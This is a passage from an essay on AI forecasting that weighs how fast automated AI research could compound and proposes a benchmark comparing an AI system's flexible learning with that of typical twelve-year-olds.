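Lambert accepts that AI will soon be superhuman at the engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that this will make experiments far easier but won't make models "dramatically different in nature". In his view, easier engineering makes good ideas more valuable, and people will still have to supply them. If he is right, companies could automate nearly all of their engineers' work in 2027 and still have models that learn less flexibly than a child.

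The remaining dispute is about how long the improvements would keep coming. Erdil calls the optimistic case a "software-only singularity", in which better AI makes better use of a fixed stock of computers and that leads to still better AI. Suppose AI doubles the efficiency of its software in the first six months. What happens next depends on whether later doublings get easier or harder:

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times the efficiency) |
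|---|---|
| 30% less time than the last | 1.6 years |
| The same time | 5 years |
| 20% more time than the last | 13 years |

Better AI makes each doubling quicker, but each doubling also becomes slower as the easy discoveries run out. Nobody has measured how these two effects will balance. Lunt made a similar complaint about *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* estimated that one step would take people 19 years, then assumed that AI would do it 25 times as fast, which gives about nine months. If the speed-up were 2.5 times, the same step would take more than seven years. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* similarly argues that AI could improve AI without solving the problem of long-term memory, but that we have no idea how far this would go.

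Even a huge acceleration might not close the gap. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. But by his own account, that much progress has already produced a model that can't learn to edit his videos. The same amount again might be enough, since GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at everything. It would help more if the automated researchers worked directly on learning from experience, and they could test their progress with Patel's unseen video games.

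### A question about the gap itself

A good forecasting question would leave out AGI and compare AI with real children. It might read:

> By 31 December 2028, will a single AI system do about as well as a typical twelve-year-old on all three parts of the test below?

| Part | What the children and the AI do | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Working out new rules | Play 20 unpublished games without instructions | Moves needed to win |
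| Noticing changes | Solve 50 familiar problems and 50 in which one condition has changed | The lower of the two scores |
| Learning over days | Spend ten hours, spread over five days, in one large unpublished game | New tasks completed on the last day |

The organisers would write all the games and problems after the company had finished training its model. The AI could keep notes and write programs, but nobody could put advice about the games into its harness. The children would be 200 twelve-year-olds from ordinary schools in several countries. All the games would be turn-based. The company would have to say which similar games its model had been trained on.

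The organisers should not require the AI to beat 100 of the 200 children on every part, because a system exactly as good as the typical child would have only an even chance of passing each part and, if the parts were independent, a 1 in 8 chance of passing all three. Lowering the threshold to 90 children would raise the chance of passing all three to about 80%. The organisers should also publish the three results separately, because the best models may already be able to pass the first part, while the third looks much harder.

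A fixed test would miss some weaknesses, so the organisers could borrow Legg's idea and pay a team to spend three months looking for tasks, of the same three kinds, that most of the children can do and the AI can't. If the team found a whole class of such tasks, rather than a few odd examples, the answer to the question would be no.

A companion question is whether AI will pass this test before or after it automates AI research. Cotra offers a usable definition of that automation as the point at which the leading AI company would be better off losing all its technical staff than losing its AI agents. Kokotajlo and Patel should expect that point to come first and AI to pass the test soon afterwards. If it came first and AI still failed the third part of the test three years later, Lambert would have been right that faster engineering doesn't change what kind of learner a model is.
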